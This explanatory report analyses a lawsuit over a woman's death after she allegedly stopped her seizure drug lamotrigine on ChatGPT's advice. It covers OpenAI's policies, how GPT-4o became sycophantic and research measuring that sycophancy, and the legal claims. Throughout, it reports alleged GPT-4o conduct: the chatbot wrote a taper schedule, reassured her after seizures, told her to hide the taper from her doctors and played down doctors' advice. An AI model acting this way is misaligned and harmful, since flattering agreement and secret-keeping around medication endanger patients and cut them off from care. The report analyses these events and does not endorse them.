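Wan's parents argue that OpenAI gave copyrighted text a firm rule and medication advice a soft one. They are right about the labels. OpenAI's Model Spec puts copyright at root level, with the example of refusing to reproduce a song's full lyrics, and medical advice two levels lower, at developer level. Medical advice was already at developer level in the February 2025 version, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reserves the term "hard rules" for the root and system levels, so the rule on medical advice was a default by the company's own definition.

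Businesses could relax the rule, but Wan could not. A root rule also applies if medical advice puts someone in immediate physical danger.

The comparison may also matter less than it seems, because no report suggests that anyone overrode the rule. GPT-4o apparently broke it while it was in force, and a higher label wouldn't by itself have made the model follow it. The parents could plausibly answer that a company trains and tests hardest for the rules it ranks highest, but OpenAI did test for this one. The GPT-4.5 system card, a safety report from early 2025, includes regulated medical advice among the requests a model shouldn't comply with, and OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-4o.

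Copyright is also easier to enforce than rules on medical advice, because a company can compare an answer with known lyrics, whereas the same dose advice may be sensible for one patient and dangerous for another.

### Why OpenAI prefers defaults

People often need usable health information when no doctor is available. Someone who has missed two doses of a seizure drug on a Saturday needs to know whether to take the next one and whom to call. A root-level ban on medical advice could leave that person with a refusal, and would stop a hospital from building a tool that gives its own staff precise doses. OpenAI argues that it should restrict users with hard rules only where nearly everyone who uses its models needs them.

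This is a good argument against banning medical advice, but a narrow hard rule would withhold much less from users. OpenAI could prohibit its models from writing a schedule for stopping a seizure drug unless a prescriber is involved, and from helping a patient hide a dose change from their doctor. A user could still ask how lamotrigine works, what its side effects are, or what a normal taper looks like. Some patients would lose useful help. For example, someone who can't afford a neurologist and is determined to stop anyway is safer with a slow taper than an abrupt one. The model could still explain the danger to them and help them find low-cost care.

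### Other rules that covered the replies

Several other parts of the Model Spec applied, some at root level. The most relevant is the ban on helping with illicit behavior, because ChatGPT allegedly advised Wan to tell an immigration examiner that a doctor had ordered her taper. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline and offer legitimate help with the claim.

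Another root rule requires models to avoid "advice that if improper could result in immediate physical harm". OpenAI could argue that the first schedule fell outside this rule, since any harm might have been days or weeks away. That would be a poor defense of ChatGPT's reply after the suspected seizure on the phone, or of its advice to stay at zero when she asked about going back on the drug, because by then a wrong answer could have harmed her the same night.

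A root rule also prohibits providing detailed steps for activities that could harm people. Its literal wording covers a dangerous taper, but it probably wasn't meant to, because its examples concern bombs, biological agents and illegal drugs, and the lamotrigine label itself describes how to taper.

The root rule on "real-world ties" prohibits the model from having a relationship with the user that undermines the user's relationships with other people. In OpenAI's example of a violation, a user complains about friends, and the model replies that people can let you down and suggests relying on it instead. ChatGPT's alleged remark that doctors' advice was essentially about avoiding risk had a similar effect, although the rule is mainly about friendship and romance.

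The guidance on mental health is more relevant to the antidepressant. Under it, models should avoid unrealistic reassurance and should not recommend specific medication. In one example, a user asks how to starve without others noticing, and the model responds that hiding the behavior isn't healthy. This guidance is only at user level, so in principle a user could override it.

Given this text, OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that it intended the alleged replies. Its better defense is the Model Spec's statement that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. OpenAI later gave several reasons for this gap, including that training can lag behind new rules and can't cover every situation. This explanation is credible because GPT-4o was an old model by January 2026, but it also means that OpenAI was selling access to a model it knew would sometimes break these rules.

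### The usage policy

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* that applied in January 2026 prohibited "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The policy governs what people do with the service, so Wan arguably broke it by asking for a taper schedule.

Lawyers and journalists saw the clause as protection for the company. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way to shift liability to users. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note from a US law firm, points out that people could still ask for medical advice as before. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI denied rumors in the autumn of 2025 that ChatGPT would stop discussing health. Earlier versions of the policy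 already contained the clause.

Users learn what is allowed mainly from what the chatbot does. If ChatGPT writes a taper schedule on request, few would guess that a separate policy page prohibits the request. So the clause was unlikely to protect a patient, though it may help OpenAI in court.

The wording has since changed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, prohibits customers from "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional, which is roughly what Wan's parents accuse OpenAI of offering. A patient asking about her own pills no longer clearly breaks the rule. The changelog doesn't mention this edit, so its date is uncertain. But the changelog entry for the new version is dated 21 October, six days before the parents sued, so their lawsuit probably didn't prompt the change.

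### GPT-4o from 2024 to its removal

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. On 25 April 2025 it updated the model, and users soon noticed that it had become excessively flattering. In one widely shared exchange, a user said they had stopped all their medication, and the model praised them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the failure in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. Users in small trials liked the new version, and the company released it although some expert testers thought its behavior seemed slightly off.

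OpenAI therefore knew almost nine months before Wan's taper that GPT-4o could become sycophantic and that this could endanger people's health. The episode is weaker evidence about the replies she received, because OpenAI had withdrawn that version of the model long before her taper.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they were attached to GPT-4o's warmth, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. If Wan was using GPT-4o in January 2026, she was almost certainly a subscriber who had selected it over a newer default. She had told ChatGPT that she saw it as a friend, which could explain the choice, but she may have had other reasons.

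On 29 January 2026, the day of Wan's medical appointment, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. It removed the model on 13 February, about a day after she died. GPT-4o was available throughout the taper because OpenAI had reversed its earlier decision to withdraw it.

### How a model learns to agree

After a chatbot's initial training on text, its developer usually trains it on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model rates higher. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analyzed a set of such comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

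Training can turn people's slight preference for agreeable answers into a chatbot's strong tendency to agree. In the standard mathematical model, the difference in score between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. If people choose the more agreeable answer 55 percent of the time, the difference is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2 ÷ β), where β controls how closely the developer keeps the chatbot to its earlier behavior. With β at 0.1, a common value in research, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, so a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree about 88 percent of the time afterward. These numbers are only an illustration, and developers also reward accuracy, which counteracts this effect.

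Ratings also come too early to reflect medical harm. A user can rate a reassuring answer within seconds, but a seizure caused by a dose cut may happen a week later.

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about users, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

In long chats, the model's earlier replies make similar ones more likely, although under the Model Spec they have no authority and shouldn't affect how it interprets its rules. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI also says that when a chat is too long for the model to process, ChatGPT drops part of the history and keeps the newest and most relevant messages. ChatGPT could therefore have dropped Wan's account of her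 seizures before she took lamotrigine while keeping the latest taper plan.

Nobody has established which of these, if any, produced the replies to Wan. Agreement with her latest message doesn't explain all of them, because ChatGPT told her to stay at zero when she asked about going back on the drug. It may have been agreeing with her original goal or continuing a plan that filled the conversation, or it may have been wrong about lamotrigine withdrawal.

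OpenAI could investigate this by asking GPT-4o Wan's key questions in a new chat, then with her stored memories, and then with the full conversation that preceded the questions. It would repeat each test many times because answers vary. If the dangerous advice appeared only with the full conversation, the length or content of the chat would be the likely cause. If it also appeared in a new chat, the model's medical knowledge or basic training would be a better explanation.

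### Sycophancy in medical answers

In controlled tests, models including GPT-4o have gone along with medical errors they could recognize. In one such study, *When helpfulness backfires* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Chen and colleagues chose 50 drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match. They asked each model to write a note telling people to avoid a drug because of new side effects and take the same drug under its other name instead. GPT-4o complied all 50 times, and the most resistant of the five models complied 42 percent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it could refuse and asked it to recall the relevant facts first, it refused and gave the correct reason in 94 percent of cases.

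The model evidently had the knowledge but used it only when the prompt encouraged it to. Something similar may have happened with Wan, since GPT-4o could very probably have explained the danger of stopping a seizure drug if someone had asked directly. But writing an illogical note on request is quite different from advising a patient over several weeks, and no one in the study was asking about their own dose.

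*SycEval* (2025), by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, tested GPT-4o and two competing models in exchanges closer to a conversation. The researchers asked mathematical and medical questions, then objected to the answers with increasingly forceful arguments. The models changed their answers to match the objection in about 58 percent of cases. Many of those changes were corrections, but in about 15 percent of all cases a model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Once a model had given way, it usually continued to do so. The figures combine mathematics with medicine, so they don't give an error rate for drug advice.

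Both studies are useful evidence about GPT-4o, but they cover models that are old by the standards of late 2026, which makes the studies poor evidence about its successors.

### Whether newer models do better

After Wan's death, OpenAI's spokesperson said that newer models were better at recognizing when someone needed urgent care. The company's own tests support the general claim that newer models follow its rules more often. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of them, GPT-5.3 Instant in 84 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. GPT-5.3 Instant, which broke the rules a little over half as often as GPT-4o, is the fairer comparison because both answer without a long reasoning stage.

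Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from testing an old model against rules written after its training. The grader was also an OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, which itself got the highest score, 89 percent. Most importantly, the test used simple everyday prompts and left longer conversations for future work, so a model could score very well and still fail in the third week of a taper.

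OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that gpt-5-main, the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning, scored about a third as high as GPT-4o on a sycophancy test, where lower is better. In 2025 OpenAI also published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria from 262 physicians. GPT-4o scored 32 percent on it, and the later reasoning model o3 scored 60 percent. These differences are large, so at least some of the improvement probably carried over to urgent symptoms.

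An independent test in 2026, reported in Nature Medicine, was less reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, the health service OpenAI launched that January, on 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied details such as the patient's sex and what relatives thought of the symptoms, producing 960 answers. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the emergencies, although it recognized textbook ones such as stroke. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to recommend less urgent care if a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, as ChatGPT itself had done in Wan's chats.

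That result is consistent with what OpenAI's spokesperson said, because a newer model can miss half of a difficult set of emergencies and still do better than GPT-4o. But it does mean that the newer model wasn't yet good enough to rely on in early 2026. OpenAI has released further models since then, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Wan's plan rested on such a premise, the belief that lamotrigine was causing her slow speech.

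A test closer to her case would simulate several weeks of chat in Chinese with a patient who is reducing a seizure drug, reports losing stretches of time, and asks whether to tell her doctor. Researchers could count how often the model writes the next dose cut and how often it tells her to call the prescriber that day. They should run the test with and without the earlier messages, because a model that gives safe advice in a new chat may still support a plan it has endorsed for weeks.

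## October to December 2026: the lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu sued OpenAI, three related companies and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Colliander gives that count but doesn't name the companies. They are probably the four that another family sued in the same court in May 2026. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) lists those four as OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI Group PBC.

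EconoTimes reports that the parents want compensation, punitive damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT's safeguards on medical advice. None of the coverage specifies the changes. The parents object in their complaint that the Model Spec treats medical advice as a default, so they probably want a firm rule instead.

### The eight claims

EconoTimes reports eight claims but names only negligence, product liability and wrongful death. Colliander adds failure to warn, and negligence through the unlicensed practice of medicine and psychology.

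The full list of claims may resemble the one in an older case. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in 2025 after his suicide, makes seven claims: strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn, negligence versions of both, unfair competition, wrongful death, and a survival action for claims Adam could have brought himself. Adding unlicensed practice makes eight. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also has a separate claim of negligence under California's business code.

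This is a guess, because Wan's parents have different lawyers, but it fits what they are asking for. California generally doesn't allow punitive damages for wrongful death but does allow them in a survival action, and plaintiffs commonly use the state's unfair competition law to seek a court order.

The table pairs the main claims with the alleged facts that seem to help each one most. The pairing and OpenAI's replies are inferences.

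| Claim | Most useful alleged facts | Likely reply from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed practice | The 25-day schedule and its changes after seizures | ChatGPT supplied information, and software can't practice medicine |
| Design defect | Reassurance after seizures; advice to hide the taper | ChatGPT is a service, and its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Failure to warn | No notice of weaker safeguards in Chinese | Users know that ChatGPT makes mistakes |
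| Wrongful death | The taper to zero; the low lamotrigine level | Epilepsy also kills patients who take their medication |

The taper schedule matters most to the unlicensed-practice claim, but the alleged advice to hide it from Wan's doctors may matter more to the case as a whole. OpenAI will presumably argue that her doctors could have stopped the taper. If ChatGPT advised her to keep it from them, it made them less able to do so.

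### Practicing medicine without a license

The family's lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, argues that ChatGPT diagnosed Wan, wrote her taper schedule and adjusted it, and that "this is practicing medicine" (translated from Colliander's Swedish). His wording closely follows section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, which makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a physical or mental condition without a license. Section 2052 is probably the main statute behind the claim.

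Writing and revising a taper schedule looks like treatment. ChatGPT's alleged claims that lamotrigine was slowing Wan's speech and that her gaps in time were her brain readjusting could count as diagnoses. The code defines diagnosis broadly, to include efforts "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever" to establish whether a person has a disorder. Prescribing fits less well, because Wan already had the tablets and ChatGPT couldn't have obtained them for her.

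California lets unlicensed practitioners such as herbalists offer many health services if they disclose that they have no license. Section 2053.5 excludes anyone who recommends stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed. The legislature wrote the section for people rather than chatbots, but it shows that lawmakers considered this kind of advice dangerous enough to single out.

Whether software can "practice" a licensed profession is unsettled. OpenAI has already faced the question over legal work. The insurer Nippon Life sued it over a woman who filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help, according to the complaint quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Colliander reports that OpenAI answers such claims by saying ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and can't practice law. The same argument would work for medicine, since a program isn't a person and can't hold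 a license.

Wan's parents can argue that OpenAI itself practiced medicine through ChatGPT, so they don't need to show that ChatGPT is a person. California courts have long applied the licensing rules to corporations that practice through employees. Applying them to a corporation that used software would be new, because no employee chose the doses, and a judge may be reluctant to stretch a criminal statute that far.

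Since 1 January 2026, about two weeks before the alleged taper began, California has barred AI developers such as OpenAI from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or blame others, and the rule doesn't settle whether OpenAI practiced medicine.

Another law that took effect the same day could help OpenAI. It prohibits AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. No report suggests that ChatGPT told Wan it was a doctor. OpenAI could argue that the legislature chose to ban false credentials but not medical advice itself. The parents could reply that the new law added a rule without repealing the old one, which seems the better reading. That reading still leaves open whether the old rule covers software.

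Under a broad reading, any tailored answer about a symptom could count as practicing medicine. That might make ordinary symptom checkers illegal, along with much of the help people get from chatbots when no doctor is available. A court could avoid this by drawing the line at a personal dosing plan for a prescription drug, which would cover this case without restricting general information.

The psychology claim looks weaker. Section 2903 of the same code requires a license to offer services that apply psychological methods to understanding or influencing behavior. ChatGPT allegedly influenced Wan by reassuring her when she was frightened and undermining her trust in her doctors. But the code describes psychotherapy as taking place in "a professional relationship", and Wan told the chatbot that she saw it as a friend. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called a similar argument about unlicensed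 psychotherapy in an earlier ChatGPT suit "unconventional" and the theories in such cases untested.

### From a broken statute to negligence

Breaking a licensing law doesn't automatically make a company liable for a death. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that OpenAI was careless if the parents show that it violated a statute, that the violation caused the death, that the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm, and that it was meant to protect people like Wan. OpenAI could rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible company trying to obey the law would have done.

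The third condition looks easy to meet, since protecting patients from incompetent treatment is a main purpose of medical licensing.

Causation is hard to prove, because a missing license doesn't itself hurt anyone. In *Brown v. Shyne*, a 1926 case about an unlicensed chiropractor, New York's highest court held that the patient had to prove the treatment was careless, even though the chiropractor had no license. New York later changed the rule by statute, and the decision doesn't bind California. But if a California judge took the same view, Wan's parents would have to prove that the schedule and the reassurances fell below a reasonable standard, much as in an ordinary negligence claim. Nicholas Poolos's opinion that stopping the drug would have been malpractice would help them.

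A bigger obstacle may be that Wan lived in Seattle, while section 2052 refers to treating people "in this state", meaning California. OpenAI could argue that California's licensing requirement is meant to protect patients in California. The parents could point out that the company runs ChatGPT from San Francisco and that its terms of use choose California law.

Washington also bans the unlicensed practice of medicine, which it defines to include advising on a disease "by any means or instrumentality". That wording would help the parents, but two other Washington rules would hurt them. Violating a statute there is usually only evidence of negligence and doesn't create a presumption of it, and courts award punitive damages only when a statute allows them. Which state's law applies could therefore change the value of the case considerably, though no outlet reports that OpenAI has raised the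 issue.

### Design, warnings and wrongful death

The product liability claims don't depend on whether ChatGPT practiced medicine. Under strict liability, the parents would only have to prove that ChatGPT had a defect that caused harm, not that OpenAI was careless.

California has used two tests for a design defect since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Few users would expect a chatbot to advise hiding a taper from a doctor, although OpenAI could argue that ordinary people have no settled expectations of such new technology. Under the second, once the parents show that the design contributed to the death, OpenAI must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

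That second test could be awkward for OpenAI because the parents could argue that users could already choose GPT-5, which did better on the company's own sycophancy evaluations, from the same menu as GPT-4o. They would still need evidence that GPT-5 would have answered Wan differently, which a general sycophancy score doesn't provide.

According to EconoTimes, they also allege that OpenAI put engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards. This allegation supports the design claim and is probably the core of the request for punitive damages, which in California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Internal messages about GPT-4o would be much better evidence of that than anything in Wan's chats. Altman's personal liability would depend on what he decided or approved, since running a company doesn't make someone liable for everything it does.

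The failure-to-warn claim concerns risks that OpenAI knew or could have known about and ordinary users didn't. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but a statement on its website isn't equivalent to a notice in a weeks-long chat. The allegation that safeguards are weaker in Chinese depends on a test that seems not to have been published. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT displays a general notice that it makes mistakes.

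A warning would also have had to change what Wan did. She often voiced doubts about the taper, so she might well have acted on a specific message such as "do not change a seizure drug without your prescriber". She might equally have ignored it because her work permission was about to run out.

The wrongful death claim lets close relatives recover for their own losses, but only if one of the other claims against OpenAI succeeds. In California, parents can usually bring it when the person who died left no spouse, partner or children, and no report mentions Wan having any. Parents can seek money for lost financial support and companionship, but not for grief.

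### OpenAI's response

In early December 2026, OpenAI's public answer was still Drew Pusateri's short statement to the Times, and no outlet had reported a formal answer to the complaint. Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and pointed to improvements in newer models. His most relevant point for the lawsuit was that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available.

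OpenAI's point about the older version is a weak defense against damages, because a company remains responsible for what it offered at the time. It is a better argument against court-ordered changes. A judge can't usefully order OpenAI to fix a model it has withdrawn, so the parents will probably need evidence that the current models still give such advice.

OpenAI's formal defense may resemble the arguments it has made in other cases. In the Raine case, it argued that ChatGPT had directed the teenager more than 100 times to seek help and that a full reading of his chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also pointed to risk factors that predated his use of the chatbot.

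OpenAI could make a similar argument here with stronger medical facts, since Wan had had epilepsy for 17 years. But her illness was under better control before the taper, and the Times found that ChatGPT mostly didn't send her to a doctor. A full reading of the chats may therefore help OpenAI less than it hopes one will in the Raine case.

### Causation and Wan's own choices

Under California law, a defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Wan's parents have to show that ChatGPT led her to stop lamotrigine and that stopping it contributed to her death. The medical link between stopping the drug and her death is probable but uncertain.

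OpenAI's best evidence on the first link is that Wan raised the idea of a lower dose herself and had a pressing reason to want one, so she might have cut her dose without ChatGPT. But the parents can answer that she first asked about lowering her dose to 300 milligrams rather than stopping, and later asked about going back on the drug.

Wan's choices could reduce the damages without defeating the case. California juries divide fault by percentage in product liability cases as well as negligence cases. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and assigned 30 percent of the fault to Wan and the rest to the defendants, her parents would receive $7 million. Refusing the blood test would probably count against her. Jurors might be more forgiving of her later decisions, when she was reporting confusion and lost time.

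OpenAI may also argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. In September 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is less persuasive in Wan's case because she was both the user and the person harmed, and she described her drug, doses and symptoms in the chats. But it's possible that no employee read them, so a court may have to decide whether OpenAI is considered to know what users type into ChatGPT.

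### Product or service

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings in related cases describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". If a court accepts that, the strict liability claims would probably fail, because strict liability applies to products. The ordinary negligence claim and the claim based on unlicensed practice would survive.

Earlier rulings give both sides some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. Written advice about a drug is similar. But the court also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. In 2025 a Florida federal judge let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned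 the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

That distinction would give Wan's parents reason to focus on features such as memory, sycophancy and weak safeguards in long chats. The schedule is their most striking evidence, but it looks more like content than a design feature. They can argue that a defective design produced it, but OpenAI will surely say that the complaint is really about what ChatGPT wrote.

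OpenAI might also invoke the First Amendment or Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) discusses both as likely defenses. Section 230 seems unlikely to apply because ChatGPT wrote the replies. The First Amendment defense is stronger, though courts have usually allowed states to regulate personal medical treatment even when it involves talking.

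### The coordinated cases

A day after the parents filed, Colliander reported that Wan's case had joined a group of California suits against OpenAI that one San Francisco judge handles together. Adding a case normally requires a request and time for objections, so the formal order may have come later.

The group began with 12 cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, approved the coordination and paused the cases until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father and a bank suing over another death opposed it. Coordination spares OpenAI from answering the same questions in several courts, but it can delay a family whose case is already well advanced.

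Each family keeps its own case and must prove its own facts. The families share the preparation for trial, including access to OpenAI's documents and rulings on common questions such as whether ChatGPT is a product. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing plaintiffs, describes the common allegation in its *Case Update* as a defect in GPT-4o, the model Wan used. Documents about the model's training and release could therefore help her parents as well as the other families. Most of the original cases involve suicide or delusions, so the other families' evidence will be much less useful on lamotrigine and SUDEP.

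*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen cases in July and lawyers' predictions of 50 or more. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reported 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December. Focal News is a small site, and its article closely resembles a KQED report of the same day, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain. The article still described the product question as central, which suggests that the judge had not decided it.

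A federal court could rule before the state court does. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to put a related federal suit on hold for the state case. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was responsible. Swift expected the state litigation to last for years.

### Other suits over medical advice

Two other San Francisco suits from 2026 resemble Wan's more than most of the coordinated cases do. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student in California, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, and his parents sued on 12 May 2026. Their complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), alleges that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested he could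 add the antihistamine Benadryl.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, survived. He says that for six weeks ChatGPT attributed the symptoms of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, to something else. Hansen writes in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* that Winters sought medical attention almost too late. According to a Tech Justice Law press release, Winters also accuses OpenAI of the unauthorized practice of medicine and of exploiting his religious beliefs to keep him using ChatGPT.

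| | Wan | Nelson | Winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged advice | Stop a prescribed drug in about 25 days and hide it | Combine sedating drugs | Symptoms had another cause |
| Outcome | Death from SUDEP | Death from overdose | Survived a pulmonary embolism |
| Suit filed | October 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 |

Nelson's parents may have the simplest medical case, because combining sedating drugs can kill an otherwise healthy person within hours. But they may face a harder argument about choice, since their son was apparently taking the drugs for their effects. Winters can testify about what he would have done with better advice, which nobody can do for Wan. Her parents have the most detailed record of treatment, with a dated schedule, reported revisions and her own descriptions of her symptoms along the way. Her case is therefore probably the best of the three for testing whether an AI company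 can practice medicine.

No outlet has reported a ruling on the merits in either of the other suits. Winters lived in Florida, so the court in his case may also have to decide whether California's licensing law protects patients in other states. A decision for him on that point would help Wan's parents, although it wouldn't settle whether the advice caused her death.
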